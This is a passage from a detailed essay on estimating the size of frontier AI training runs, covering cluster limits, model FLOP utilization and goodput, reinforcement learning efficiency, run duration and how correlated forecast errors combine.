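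A ceiling close to the median estimate mainly lowers the top of the range. At the end of 2025, a fifth of OpenAI's fleet was 350,000 H100e, with an error factor of about 2.6, so the range is 135,000 to 910,000. If the run had to fit into Fairwater Atlanta, the top would fall to 370,000 and the bottom would stay at 135,000.

The network limits are further away. The lower one is 2e28 FLOP for a three-month run, which would take about 6 million H100s at 40% of their 16-bit peak, the top of the range for January 2028. At Llama 3's batch size, this limit would be more than ten times higher. The latency limit, around 1e31 FLOP, is unlikely to constrain any run this decade because it is well above the 2e29 FLOP that Epoch forecast for 2030.

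### The error factor

Epoch AI expects its estimates for the largest sites to be within a factor of 1.3 of the true value 80% of the time, an error factor of about 1.4. The number of chips that can work together is less certain, because a company may divide its site between several uses or connect it to others. For a run starting in the next year, a reasonable estimate is a median of 1.2 million H100e with an error factor of 2. The bottom of that range, 600,000, is about half of Colossus 2. To reach the top, 2.4 million, a developer would have to connect two or three of the largest sites.

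In a three-year forecast, the difference between growth of 2.3× and 5.1× a year alone creates an uncertainty of a factor of 3 to 4 on either side of the trend. Adding the uncertainty about connected sites brings the error factor to about **4**. A forecaster who expects developers to connect their sites routinely by then can leave out the single-site ceiling, because the number of chips a developer sets aside for the run will be the tighter limit.

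## How much of the chips' peak speed a run achieves

In 2026, the AI company Reflection pretrained a model called Beam on 6,144 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. According to the company's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the chips did useful work at 21% of their peak rate when training ran smoothly. Over the full 21.9 days, they averaged about 13%, because failures, restarts and other jobs took up much of the time. A forecaster who multiplies chips by peak rate and calendar time needs the 13% figure, because using 21% would make the run look about 1.6 times as large as it was.

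### What MFU measures

MFU compares the useful operations in a run with what the chips could do at their peak rate:

**MFU = (tokens per second × useful FLOP per token) ÷ (number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip)**

Chips have to keep intermediate results in memory until they calculate the adjustments to the model. When memory is short, developers discard some of these results and calculate them again later, a technique called recomputation. Hardware FLOP utilization (HFU) includes the repeated operations, while MFU excludes them because they don't count as useful. If the chips repeat the whole prediction step, they perform 8 operations per parameter per token instead of 6, so an HFU of 40% corresponds to an MFU of 30%. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (Tao, Bhagia and colleagues, 2026) found that recomputing every layer reduced throughput by 21% in a test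 on four B300 chips.

Monitoring tools usually report "GPU utilization" as the share of time a chip is doing anything. A chip waiting for data from memory can still count as busy, so this figure can stay high while MFU falls, as *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) explains.

Even a chip that did nothing but multiply would not reach its peak speed. In *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale*, Nvidia researchers Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues (2026) ran one large 16-bit multiplication continuously on an H100. Power and heat limits held the chip's clock to an average of 1,352 MHz, while the published peak assumes 1,830 MHz. The slower clock alone put the chip's maximum speed about a quarter below the published peak.

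### Counting useful operations

The usual estimate of the number of operations in a training run is 6 × parameters × tokens. A mixture-of-experts model uses only a few of its many subnetworks, called experts, for each token, so the estimate should include only the parameters active for each token. Beam has 501 billion parameters but uses 23.4 billion per token, so counting all of them would overstate the number of operations by a factor of 21.

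The rule leaves out attention, the work of relating tokens to one another. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives this as an extra 12 × layers × width × sequence length operations per token, where width is the number of values that represent a token inside the model. For Llama 3.1 405B, which has 126 layers and a width of 16,384, attention adds 8% to the count with sequences of 8,192 tokens and more than doubles the count with sequences of 131,072 tokens.

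Published MFUs for long sequences therefore depend on whether the developer counted attention. Nvidia's *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) benchmarks Qwen3-235B on GB300s. Going from 4,096-token to 131,072-token sequences cut the tokens processed per second by 76%, but the reported FLOP/s per chip rose by 18% because the count includes attention. Reflection leaves attention out, which explains part of the drop in its MFU when it trained Beam on longer sequences, to 13.7% at 32,000 tokens and 7.7% at 512,000. Measuring run size as 6 × active parameters × tokens also leaves attention out, so a forecaster who does this should use an MFU that excludes it. The choice makes little difference for ordinary pretraining, since attention was about 2% of Beam's total.

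Training software can also miscount a model's operations. Pedersen and colleagues found a 288-chip job with a reported MFU of 54%, which made it look like one of the best in Nvidia's fleet. The software had assumed that the model's experts were wider than they were, and the correct count gave an MFU of 18%. Forecasters should be suspicious of an MFU above 50% for an unusual model design.

### Failures and restarts

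Reflection defines goodput as the share of a run's total time spent on training steps that end up in the final model. It excludes time spent detecting failures and restarting, as well as steps that the developer has to repeat because they came after the last saved copy of the model. The useful work in a run is then

**useful FLOP = chips × peak FLOP/s × seconds × MFU × goodput**

*Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) uses the same two factors in reverse, to calculate how much chip time a run of a given size needs.

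Beam's goodput was 77%. The run recovered from 103 interruptions, with a median of 9.7 minutes until the first new step. The chips then took 34 more minutes to get back to 90% of their normal speed. These slow periods lowered average MFU from 21% to 18%. Reflection also spent 1.7 days using the cluster for other purposes.

Beam's published size provides a check:

- useful work: 6 × 23.4 billion × 23.8 trillion tokens ≈ 3.3e24 FLOP
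- work at full speed: 6,144 × 2.25e15 × 1.89 million seconds ≈ 2.6e25 FLOP
- share achieved: about 13%

Multiplying the 18% MFU by the 77% goodput gives 14%, which is close enough.

Goodput can improve quickly. Reflection restarted the run with a batch of fixes before the last fifth of the steps, and goodput rose from 73% to 92%. Meta, using more than twice as many chips, spent just over 90% of its time on useful training, so 90% is a reasonable assumption for an experienced developer.

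Reflection also used only 64 of the 72 chips in each rack for the main job. The other eight were spares, which ran less important work until the main job needed them. Counting every chip in such a cluster will overstate the run by an eighth.

### Measured values

The figures below come from both complete runs and short benchmarks. The 8-bit peak speed is twice the 16-bit peak on all these chips, and the 4-bit peak of a GB200 is four times its 16-bit peak.

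| Training | Chips | Type of model | Number format | Share of 16-bit peak | Share of peak for that format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 8,192–16,384 H100s | Dense | 16-bit | 38–43% | 38–43% |
| DeepSeek-V3 design, Nvidia benchmark | 1,024 H100s | Mixture of experts | 8-bit | 37% | 19% |
| Same design | 256 GB200s | Mixture of experts | 16-bit | 34% | 34% |
| Same design | 256 GB200s | Mixture of experts | 8-bit | 42% | 21% |
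| Olmo-core tests, 13–296 billion parameters | 16–512 B300s | Mixture of experts | 16-bit | 34–40% | 34–40% |
| Olmo-core test, 1.2 trillion parameters | 512 B300s | Mixture of experts | Mostly 8-bit | 38% | 19% |
| Beam pretraining, running smoothly | 6,144 GB300s | Mixture of experts | 16-bit | 21% | 21% |
| 4-bit pretraining tests | GB200s | Dense | Mostly 4-bit | 63–88% | 16–22% |

The benchmarks probably overstate the speed of real training runs. Tao and colleagues sent equal or random numbers of tokens to each expert, as did Nvidia, whereas a real model learns to send more tokens to some experts, which overloads the chips that hold them. In the Olmo-core tests, real routing was 1% slower for the smallest model and 9% slower for the second smallest. The Olmo-core figures are also the best of several attempts.

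Ordinary training jobs have lower MFU. Pedersen and colleagues found an average of 25% across 608 jobs that an Nvidia research group ran on H100s in 2025. Many of these were probably experiments that nobody had spent months optimizing, so a developer's largest run should do better.

### Why sparse models and new chips run slower

Chips do less arithmetic for each byte they move when training mixture-of-experts models. They must send every token to its experts and then collect the results. In Nvidia's H100 benchmark, the experts were spread over eight servers, and the standard way of exchanging tokens would have taken nearly half of each step. The multiplications are also smaller and harder to run efficiently. According to *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core*, matrix multiplication takes about 70% of the time for Llama 3 405B but less than 50% for DeepSeek-V3.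 These models can still be a good choice despite their lower MFU, because they need far fewer operations for the same performance.

New chips need new software, which takes time to mature. Reflection found an error in the available attention software for Nvidia's Blackwell generation and changed the model's design partly to avoid it. It also found that one small routine kept the chips from communicating while they calculated, and replacing it shortened each step by 10%. Another bug, in Nvidia's communication software, left jobs hanging when a network card failed.

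Faster chips can expose new bottlenecks too. On GB200s, 72 chips share fast links, so Nvidia could keep the exchange between experts inside a rack. The main limit then became the CPUs, which couldn't send the chips instructions fast enough.

### Using the wrong peak

The most costly mistake with MFU is to take a figure measured against the 16-bit peak and apply it to the 8-bit peak. In Nvidia's benchmark of the DeepSeek-V3 design, an H100 delivered 3.68e14 useful FLOP/s in 8-bit training, which is 37% of the 16-bit peak or 19% of the 8-bit peak. For 100,000 such chips over 100 days:

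- 16-bit peak, correct MFU: 100,000 × 9.89e14 × 0.37 × 8.64e6 ≈ 3.2e26 FLOP
- 8-bit peak, correct MFU: 100,000 × 1.979e15 × 0.186 × 8.64e6 ≈ 3.2e26 FLOP
- 8-bit peak, 16-bit MFU: 100,000 × 1.979e15 × 0.37 × 8.64e6 ≈ 6.3e26 FLOP

A typical MFU from 16-bit training doesn't apply to 8-bit training either, because 8-bit numbers speed up only the multiplications. On GB200s, switching to 8-bit doubled the peak but made training just 22% faster. Pedersen and colleagues saw an extreme case in a run on 6,144 GB200s that normally mixed 4-, 8- and 16-bit arithmetic. When they temporarily switched to 16-bit only, throughput stayed about the same, so the reported MFU went up.

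Epoch AI assumed in its 2024 forecast that training runs would achieve 40% of the chips' 8-bit peak. That equals 80% of the 16-bit peak, about twice what any 8-bit test in the table achieved. If runs achieved 20% of the 8-bit peak instead, Epoch's chip-based estimate for 2030 would fall from 9e29 to about 4.5e29 FLOP, and a 100-day run on all of Colossus 2 would use about 3.8e27 FLOP instead of 7.6e27.

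Epoch's assumption could still be right for 2030 if developers move to 4-bit training. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) reports speeds 1.5 to 2 times those of 16-bit training on GB200s, which puts the fastest version at almost 90% of the 16-bit peak. But those tests used a dense model, and a mixture-of-experts model would probably gain less.

The safest approach is to state MFU as a share of the 16-bit peak for every run, whatever format the developer uses. This also works with H100e, because a chip's speed relative to an H100 is nearly the same in 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic.

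### Reinforcement learning

For reinforcement learning, *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts 2 FLOP per parameter per token for generating attempts at the tasks and 6 for updating the model, or 8 in total. Some methods also run a second copy of the model for comparison, which adds another 2.

Writing accounts for a quarter of the operations but takes up most of the training time, because its speed depends on how fast the chips can read memory. For Qwen3, *FengHuang* (2025) estimates that writing needs about 100 times as much memory traffic per operation as reading a prompt. *History Rhymes* (2025) found that writing took 91% of the time when training a mathematics model and 84% for a coding model. *EfficientRollout* (2026) puts the share at nearly 70% on average, and *BatchGen* (2026) at 60–80%.

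Long attempts reduce the achieved speed further, because chips that have finished wait for the slowest. In BatchGen's tests, finishing the last few attempts took 30–80% of the generation time, and most of the chips were idle during that period.

These figures are enough to estimate the utilization of the whole process, if no second copy is involved:

**overall MFU = MFU during updates × (1 − share of chip time spent writing) × 8/6**

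If updates run at 30%, the result is 16% when writing takes 60% of the time, 8% at 80%, and under 4% at 91%.

Reflection's reinforcement learning run used about 10,500 GB300s. For each chip updating the model, 3.9 to 5.4 chips were writing text, so writing took 80–84% of the chips. The company hasn't published an MFU for this stage, but the formula gives 6–8% if updates ran at 30% MFU, and 4–6% if they ran at Beam's pretraining MFU of 21%.

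Published MFUs for reinforcement learning are often much higher than the overall MFU because they leave out the slow part of the process. *Planner-R1* (2025) explains that verl, a popular training software package, measures MFU only while the chips are updating the model. *ThunderSync* (2026) also counts only the operations in those updates but divides by the time for the whole cycle, so its figures can't be compared with verl's, and neither can be compared with an overall MFU.

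Utilization should improve as developers reduce the time chips spend waiting. *Miles v0.1* (2026) describes software in which some chips generate attempts continuously while others update the model with whatever attempts are ready. Reflection used a similar method for Beam. It needed one because half of Beam's attempts finished within about 12 minutes, but roughly one update in five included an attempt that took more than six hours. The method removes much of the waiting, but generating each token still requires a lot of memory traffic.

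### What the uncertainty does to a mixed run

The two ranges that Denain and Wu gave for the MFU of reinforcement learning, 5–20% and 1–10%, have geometric midpoints of 10% and 3.2%, a difference of more than a factor of three. With 23% for pretraining, the midpoint of their 15–35%, the average for a whole run depends on how the chips divide their time:

| Share of chip time on reinforcement learning | Average MFU, using 10% | Average MFU, using 3.2% | Ratio |
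|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23% | 23% | 1.0 |
| 25% | 20% | 18% | 1.1 |
| 50% | 16% | 13% | 1.3 |
| 75% | 13% | 8% | 1.6 |
| All | 10% | 3.2% | 3.2 |

The disagreement barely matters for a run that is mostly pretraining, but it becomes one of the larger errors in the conversion if most of the run is reinforcement learning. Estimates based on how much time the chips spend generating text range from about 4% to 16% of peak speed, so 6% is a sensible middle value.

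The table weights MFU by chip time. If a forecaster knows instead that half of a run's *operations* are reinforcement learning, that half takes 70% of the chip time with an MFU of 10%, or 88% with an MFU of 3.2%. The run's average MFU is then 14% or 6%, so the choice of range changes the answer by a factor of 2.5.

### Whether MFU falls as clusters grow

The clearest public comparison comes from Meta, whose MFU for Llama 3.1 405B fell from 43% on 8,192 chips to 41% on 16,384. Both configurations used the same batch size, so each chip had less work per step on the larger cluster. If every further doubling reduced MFU by the same proportion, a run on a million chips would reach about 31%. Larger models and batches would offset some of this decline by giving each chip more work.

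Other evidence is harder to interpret because the models differ as well as the number of chips. In the Nvidia jobs, average MFU was 29% on 8 chips, 35% on 1,024 and 14% on 5,888. The Olmo-core results fall from 40% on 16 chips to 34% on 512, while the models grow from 13 billion to 296 billion parameters.

Hardware improvements are counteracting the effect of larger clusters on MFU. In Nvidia's benchmark, the DeepSeek-V3 design reached a slightly higher share of the 8-bit peak on GB200s than on H100s, partly because fast links connect larger groups of GB200s. Software for each chip generation also improves over time. A forecaster should probably assume that pretraining MFU stays flat as clusters grow, or falls slightly if the number of chips rises much faster than the batch size. The shift towards reinforcement learning is likely to lower the average MFU of a whole run more than cluster size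 does.

### The error factor

If a developer has published its MFU and goodput, the remaining error factor is about 1.1. More often, a forecaster knows only the chips and dates of a pretraining run. Llama 3.1's run achieved about 35% of the 16-bit peak over its whole length, and most of the mixture-of-experts benchmarks would come to 31–38% with a goodput of 90%. Real routing and less careful tuning would lower that a little. These figures suggest a median of **30% of the 16-bit peak, with an error factor of 1.5**, which gives a range of 20–45%. Beam's 13% is below this range, but Beam was the first open-weight model from a new company, and a leading developer should do better.

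If a future run with a lot of reinforcement learning spends half its chip time on pretraining at 30% of peak speed and half on reinforcement learning at 6%, it averages **18%, with an error factor of about 2**. A run would achieve close to 9%, the bottom of that range, if reinforcement learning took three-quarters of the time and went badly. Reaching 36%, the top, would require mostly pretraining and good engineering. Dean's 30% is 1.7 times the 18% median, and Epoch's 40% of the 8-bit peak is more than four times the median.

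## How long a run lasts

At 30% of their 16-bit peak, 200,000 H100s perform about 5e24 FLOP a day. A 100-day run on them uses 5e26 FLOP, and a 200-day run uses 1e27. A developer can therefore double the size of a run by training for twice as long, without more chips or power.

Forecasts for 2030 depend on how long runs last. In 2024, Epoch AI expected a run of 2e29 FLOP to need about 6 GW. That run would use 5,000 times as much computation as the one that trained Llama 3.1 405B, which used 27 MW. Epoch expected power to grow much less than computation because chips would do four times as much computation per watt, 8-bit arithmetic would double that, and the run would last three times as long. If it lasted only as long as Llama's, it would need about 17 GW, twice what Epoch thought one developer could get.

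### Why developers don't train for longer

A long run ties up chips that the developer needs for other work and delays the model's release while rivals improve their products. Epoch AI thinks market pressure is probably why OpenAI did not spend more time on GPT-5's post-training.

Even a developer with no rivals would have a reason to keep runs short. Chips and training methods improve so quickly that a run started later can overtake one already under way. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022) used this idea in *The longest training run* to calculate the longest run worth doing.

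In their model, a developer with a fixed budget and a deadline chooses when to buy chips and start training. Starting early gives more time to train, while starting late gives more computation per dollar and better methods. If these improve at a continuous rate of g a year, a run of L years that ends at the deadline achieves

**result = constant × L × e^(−gL)**

L is the training time in years, and e^(−gL) is the penalty for starting L years before the deadline with older chips and methods. Their product is highest when L = 1/g, so faster progress (a higher g) means shorter runs.

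Epoch AI updated the numbers in 2025. It estimated that computation per dollar grows 1.35× a year, and that better algorithms make the same computation worth 3× as much each year. The rate g is the sum of the natural logarithms of the two:

- g = ln(1.35) + ln(3) ≈ 0.30 + 1.10 = 1.40
- L = 1 ÷ 1.40 ≈ 0.72 years, or 8.6 months

The 90% interval is 6.1 to 14.2 months. It is wide mainly because algorithmic progress could be anywhere from 2× to 6× a year.

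Multiplying 1.35 by 3 gives an improvement of about 4× a year, or 2× every six months. A run from July to December therefore ends level with one from January to December on the same budget. The formula gives these results for other lengths:

| Length of run | Result, compared with the best length |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 67% |
| 6 months | 94% |
| 8.6 months | 100% |
| 12 months | 94% |
| 18 months | 70% |
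| 24 months | 46% |

The result barely changes for runs between 6 and 12 months long. Even a three-month run achieves two-thirds of the best result while using the chips for about a third of the time, which leaves them free for experiments or another model. This is probably part of why actual runs are much shorter than 8.6 months.

Unlike a run's size in FLOP, these results account for better algorithms. A 12-month run would perform 28% more operations than an 8.6-month run but produce a worse model.

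### How firm the limit is

The 2022 article gave very different limits depending on what improves while the developer waits:

| What improves | Longest run |
|---|---|
| Chips | 3.6 years |
| Chips and algorithms | 1.2 years |
| Chips and budget | 9.1 months |
| Chips, algorithms and budget | 6.5 months |
| Chips, algorithms and budget, with new chips joining the run | 10.2 months |

In May 2026, Sevilla and colleagues added the case where a developer can bring in more chips during a run. Such a developer has less reason to wait for a larger budget, because it can spend new money when it arrives, but it may have to keep the training methods it started with.

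Epoch's 2025 update left budgets out because developers can add chips during a run. But budgets still matter in that case. When a cluster grows during a run, most of the computation happens late, so skipping the first few months loses little computation and lets the developer start with better methods. Combining Epoch's 2025 rates for chips and algorithms with its 2022 rate for budgets gives a limit of about 6.6 months instead of 8.6.

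The limit would be longer if developers could improve their methods during a run. It would be shorter if progress were hard to predict, because developers would have more reason to avoid long commitments. Renting also favours short runs, because a developer can wait and then rent many more chips for a few weeks. This works better for small runs than for the largest ones, which already need much of a developer's fleet.

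Another objection is that developers don't usually have a fixed deadline. Sevilla and colleagues reply that many developers start runs at different times, so the largest model in any quarter will come from the developer whose run was closest to the best length. That would be true if all developers had similar budgets, but one with three times as many chips could easily train the largest model even with a run of the wrong length. The calculation is more useful as a rough upper limit than as a prediction.

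### Whether runs are getting longer

Epoch AI found that training time for notable AI models of all kinds had grown about 1.2× a year since 2010. The tripling in its forecast for 2030 is based on this trend. For the largest models, Epoch AI estimated faster growth of 1.53× a year since 2018 (80% interval: 1.37× to 1.71×). Its latest estimate, for leading language models since 2020, is 1.4× a year (90% interval: 1.3× to 1.5×).

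Longer runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. The compute used in the largest runs grew about 4.2× a year over that period, and would have grown about 2.7× a year if their length had stayed the same.

If run length grows 1.4× a year from 90 days in early 2024, it will reach 8.6 months by spring 2027. Epoch AI expects the trend to reach its limit in May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029.

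The trend toward longer runs may already have stopped. In Epoch's data, GPT-4, released in March 2023, trained for 95 days, and xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, trained for 90 days. If run length had grown 1.4× a year after GPT-4, Grok 3 would have trained for about 180 days. Much of the earlier increase came from short runs at the start of the period, such as GPT-3's 15 days. But most of the recent figures are estimates, so they are weak evidence that the trend has stopped.

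### Durations on record

| Model | Release | Days of pretraining | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 90–100 | Outside estimate |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | December 2023 | 100 | Outside estimate |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 72–89 | Outside estimates; Meta disclosed chip-hours |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 90–165 | Outside estimate |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 90 | Outside estimate |
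| Beam | 2026 | 21.9 | Disclosed |
| EngGPT2 | 2026 | 23 | Disclosed |

The GPT-4 range comes from Lee. The developers that disclosed a duration trained much smaller models. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes a model trained with 5.7e22 FLOP in total, nearly 700 times less than Llama 3.1 405B.

Epoch AI has published two durations for Llama's training run, 72 days and 89 days. If the run took 89 days, Meta's reported chip-hours would imply an average of 14,400 chips, which is plausible because Meta used only 8,192 for part of the run. The difference doesn't affect the size of the run, since the number of chip-hours is the same either way.

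Public dates put an upper limit on the length of Grok 3's training run. Elon Musk announced on 2 September 2024 that xAI's Colossus cluster of 100,000 H100s was online (Fortune, 2024), and xAI released the model 168 days later. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk confirms that Grok 3 is coming soon* inferred from the timing that pretraining took place on that cluster.

The 90-day estimate may be too short. Epoch estimates that training Grok 3 took 3.5e26 FLOP. To do that in 90 days, 100,000 H100s would have to run at 45% of their 16-bit peak. At 30%, they would need 137 days, which still fits between the two dates.

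Much longer runs are possible. Epoch's data includes a 180-day run for the language model Falcon-180B and a 296-day run for OpenAI Five, a system that learned to play the video game Dota 2 through reinforcement learning.

### When a run starts and ends

A run starts with the first training step that contributes to the released model and ends with the last one. Restarting from a saved copy continues the same run, and the time lost belongs in the utilization estimate.

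Developers often announce the end of training earlier than that. In May 2026, Musk said that xAI's Grok V9-Medium had completed training, according to Basenor's *Grok V9-Medium (1.5T) Finishes Training, Release in 2-3 Weeks* (2026). Fine-tuning was still under way, and reinforcement learning had not started. A forecaster who used the date of that announcement would leave out all the later training.

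Several models can also share the same pretraining. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5* (2026), OpenAI did not fully retrain a base model between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5, which came out in April 2026. Models released in between, such as GPT-5.4, therefore built on earlier bases. The operations used to train a base count towards the size of every model built on it, but the chips did that work only once. The months between the end of pretraining and the start of further training don't count towards the run's duration.

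In Dean's forecast, Agent-2, Agent-3 and Agent-4 all build on one large model. Agent-2 alone takes 12 months and 2e28 FLOP, while the whole sequence takes 21 months and 4e28 FLOP, so counting the sequence as a single run doubles the compute estimate.

Different stages of a run may also use different numbers of chips. EngGPT2's main pretraining and long-context training used up to 512 chips and took about 24 days. Another week of training used only 64 chips. Multiplying 512 chips by all 31 days gives 379,000 chip-hours, but the three stages used only about 249,000. When the stages are known, it is better to calculate them separately:

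**run FLOP = the sum, over all stages, of chips × peak rate per chip × MFU × seconds**

### When the cluster grows during a run

Suppose a run lasts 120 days and starts on 100,000 H100s, and the developer adds another 100,000 halfway through:

- first 60 days: 100,000 × 60 = 6 million chip-days
- last 60 days: 200,000 × 60 = 12 million chip-days
- average: 18 million ÷ 120 = 150,000 chips

At 30% of the 16-bit peak, the run comes to 4.6e26 FLOP. Using the starting number of chips for the whole run would give 3.1e26, and using the final number would give 6.2e26. The run would come to 5.4e26 FLOP if the extra chips arrived after 30 days and 3.8e26 if they arrived after 90.

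If the number of chips grows smoothly by a factor of G during the run, the average is

**average chips = chips at the start × (G − 1) ÷ ln(G)**

If the number of chips in a run grows 4× a year, the average is 1.27 times the starting number over four months and 2.16 times over a full year. Dean's calculation already uses the world's chip stock during each training period, so applying this correction to it would count the growth twice.

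New chips in a data centre don't necessarily join a run already under way. According to xAI's *Our gigafactory of compute*, the company doubled Colossus to 200,000 chips in 92 days. Some of the new chips may have arrived while Grok 3 was training, but Tom's Hardware put the number used for pretraining at about 100,000. If the run stayed at that size, a forecaster who used the size of the expanded cluster would overestimate the run by a factor of two.

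### What the forecasters assumed

All the large runs in the table fall within the two-to-nine-month range that Epoch assumed for 2030. The range's geometric midpoint, 4.2 months, is about a third longer than the typical estimate for those runs. This length is reasonable for 2030, since runs may get longer, but slightly high for a forecast of the next year or two.

Dean's periods of 5 to 12 months look long in comparison, but they include post-training. Agent-1's eight months, for example, are about twice the central estimate for GPT-4.5. The company in the forecast is also training a new model in 28 of the 30 months from October 2024 to March 2027, so Dean's method is closer to dividing a yearly budget among models than to estimating the length of one pretraining run. Replacing Agent-1's eight months with three, without also raising the share of chips, would probably make the forecast too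 low.

### The error factor

If two to nine months is a 90% interval, the error factor is 2.1. The other ranges in Epoch's forecast are 80% intervals, and treating this one as an 80% interval would raise the error factor to 2.6. That seems too wide, because the large language-model runs in the table all lasted two to six months. A sensible assumption for a future run is **4.2 months, with an error factor of about 2.1**.

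## How the errors combine when the factors are correlated

The error factors for a forecast one year ahead combine to 28, their product, only if every step errs in the same direction. If the errors are unrelated, some overestimates cancel some underestimates, and the combined error factor is about 4.4. The true figure depends on which errors tend to occur together.

### Turning a product into a sum

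The size of a run is a product, and the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms:

ln(run FLOP) = ln(chips sold) + ln(working share) + ln(developer share) + ln(run share) + ln(peak rate) + ln(MFU) + ln(seconds)

The peak rate is known, so it adds no error. The error in the total is the sum of the errors in the other terms. With two terms whose errors are a and b, squaring the total gives

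(a + b)² = a² + b² + 2ab

Over many forecasts, the average of a² is the variance of the first error, and the average of b² is the variance of the second. The average of ab is their covariance, which is positive if the errors usually have the same sign, negative if they usually have opposite signs, and zero if they are unrelated. Longer chains have one such term for each pair of factors:

**variance of ln(run) = sum of the variances + 2 × sum of the covariances of all pairs**

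A covariance equals ρ × σ₁ × σ₂, where ρ is the correlation, which runs from −1 to +1, and each σ is a standard deviation, the square root of the variance.

To use the rule, a forecaster has to convert published ranges into standard deviations. If the logarithm of a factor follows a normal distribution, a 90% interval is 3.29 standard deviations wide and an 80% interval is 2.56 wide:

- from a 90% interval: σ = ln(high ÷ low) ÷ 3.29
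- from an 80% interval: σ = ln(high ÷ low) ÷ 2.56
- from an error factor k: σ = ln(k) ÷ 1.645
- back to an error factor: k = e^(1.645σ)

GPT-4.5 is a short example because its chain of factors starts with the size of the cluster. Epoch AI gives 80% ranges of 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for the cluster and 90 to 165 days for the training time. Pretraining MFU has an error factor of 1.5.

- chips: ln(2.5) ÷ 2.56 = 0.36, and its square is 0.128
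- days: ln(1.83) ÷ 2.56 = 0.24, and its square is 0.056
- MFU: ln(1.5) ÷ 1.645 = 0.25, and its square is 0.061

The squares add up to 0.245, and the square root, 0.495, corresponds to an error factor of 2.3. So even with a fairly good idea of the cluster and the dates, an outsider can't estimate the run's size to within a factor of two.

### An error budget for one forecast

The same method works for a chain that starts from chip supply. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. Growth of 2.5× brings the total to 50 million a year later, and about 80% of those are in service. The other medians and error factors below come from the individual steps, and the MFU is for a run with a lot of reinforcement learning.

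| Factor | Median | Error factor | σ | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips sold by the end of 2026 | 50M H100e | 1.4 | 0.20 | 5% |
| Working share | 80% | 1.26 | 0.14 | 2% |
| Developer share | 12% | 1.5 | 0.25 | 7% |
| Run share | 20% | 2.5 | 0.56 | 38% |
| MFU, of the 16-bit peak | 18% | 2 | 0.42 | 22% |
| Duration | 4.2 months | 2.1 | 0.45 | 25% |

The first four medians give 960,000 H100e for the run. Over 4.2 months, or 1.1e7 seconds:

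960,000 × 9.89e14 × 0.18 × 1.1e7 ≈ 1.9e27 FLOP

If the errors are independent, the variances add up to 0.81, which gives an error factor of 4.4 and a range of 4e26 to 8e27 FLOP.

Because the rule adds the squares of the standard deviations, the most uncertain factors dominate the total. The standard deviation of run share is less than three times that of chip supply, but run share contributes more than seven times as much variance. Knowing chip supply exactly would lower the error factor only from 4.4 to 4.2, while knowing run share exactly would lower it to 3.2.

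Chip supply matters more in longer forecasts. Three years ahead, the error factor is 2.5 for chip supply and 2 for developer share, which raises the combined error factor to 6.1. Chip supply then accounts for 26% of the variance, as much as run share does. A perfect forecast of chip supply would lower the combined error factor to 4.7.

Mixing up 80% and 90% intervals also changes the total. Reading two to nine months as an 80% interval, as Epoch AI did, would raise the one-year error factor from 4.4 to 5.0.

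### What a single number hides

*Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) showed how badly a product of best guesses can mislead. The Fermi paradox is the conflict between the expectation that the galaxy contains many civilisations and the lack of any sign of them. That expectation often comes from multiplying many uncertain factors, such as the fraction of suitable planets on which life begins.

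In the simplest example from Sandberg and his co-authors, nine factors multiply to give the chance that a civilisation arises around a star. Each factor is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 0.2. Using the average of 0.1 for every factor gives a chance of one in a billion, so a galaxy of 100 billion stars should have about 100 civilisations, and the probability that it has none is 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴. But when they drew each factor at random from its range, the galaxy was empty 21% of the time.

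The average chance per star is one in a billion in both calculations. With random draws, a few combinations of high values account for much of that average, and the typical result is far lower. The geometric mean of the nine-factor product is about a sixteenth of the average.

Forecasts of training runs have the same problem on a much smaller scale. The average of a lognormal distribution is e^(variance ÷ 2) times its median, which is 1.5 times for the one-year forecast and 1.8 times for the three-year one. Multiplying the factors' averages instead of their medians would give a one-year forecast of 2.8e27 FLOP instead of 1.9e27. Both are valid, but only 1.9e27 is equally likely to be too high or too low.

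A single number is least useful for questions about thresholds. Someone with only the figure of 1.9e27 FLOP would probably say that a run won't exceed 5e27 FLOP. Under the full distribution, the chance that one will is about 14%, which might well matter to a regulator or an investor.

One very uncertain factor can also outweigh all the others. In a more realistic version of their model, Sandberg and colleagues estimated a 52% chance that the expected number of civilisations in the galaxy is below one. When they set every factor except the rate at which life begins to its most optimistic published value, the chance was still 41%. Better astronomical data would barely have improved the estimate, because most of the uncertainty came from that one rate. Better data on chip packaging barely improves a one-year forecast of the largest run for the same reason: another factor is far more uncertain.

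### When a negative correlation narrows the result

The developer's share is an example. It is calculated by dividing OpenAI's fleet (error factor 1.3) by the world's working stock (error factor 1.34), which gives the share an error factor of 1.5. Multiplying the share by the same stock gives OpenAI's fleet again, so the error factor should still be 1.3. Treating the two errors as independent gives 1.6 instead.

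The mistake is the assumption of independence. If the estimate of the world's stock is too high, the share calculated from it is too low by the same ratio. The correlation between the two errors is −0.74:

- variances: 0.057 for the share + 0.032 for the stock = 0.089
- covariance term: 2 × −0.74 × 0.239 × 0.178 = −0.063
- total: 0.026, for an error factor of 1.3

The one-year budget above contains this double counting. Correcting it would lower the total from 4.4 to about 4.2.

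### Which factors move together

Most of the other correlations are matters of judgement, because nobody has a long series of forecasts and outcomes from which to measure them. We can still work out their likely signs.

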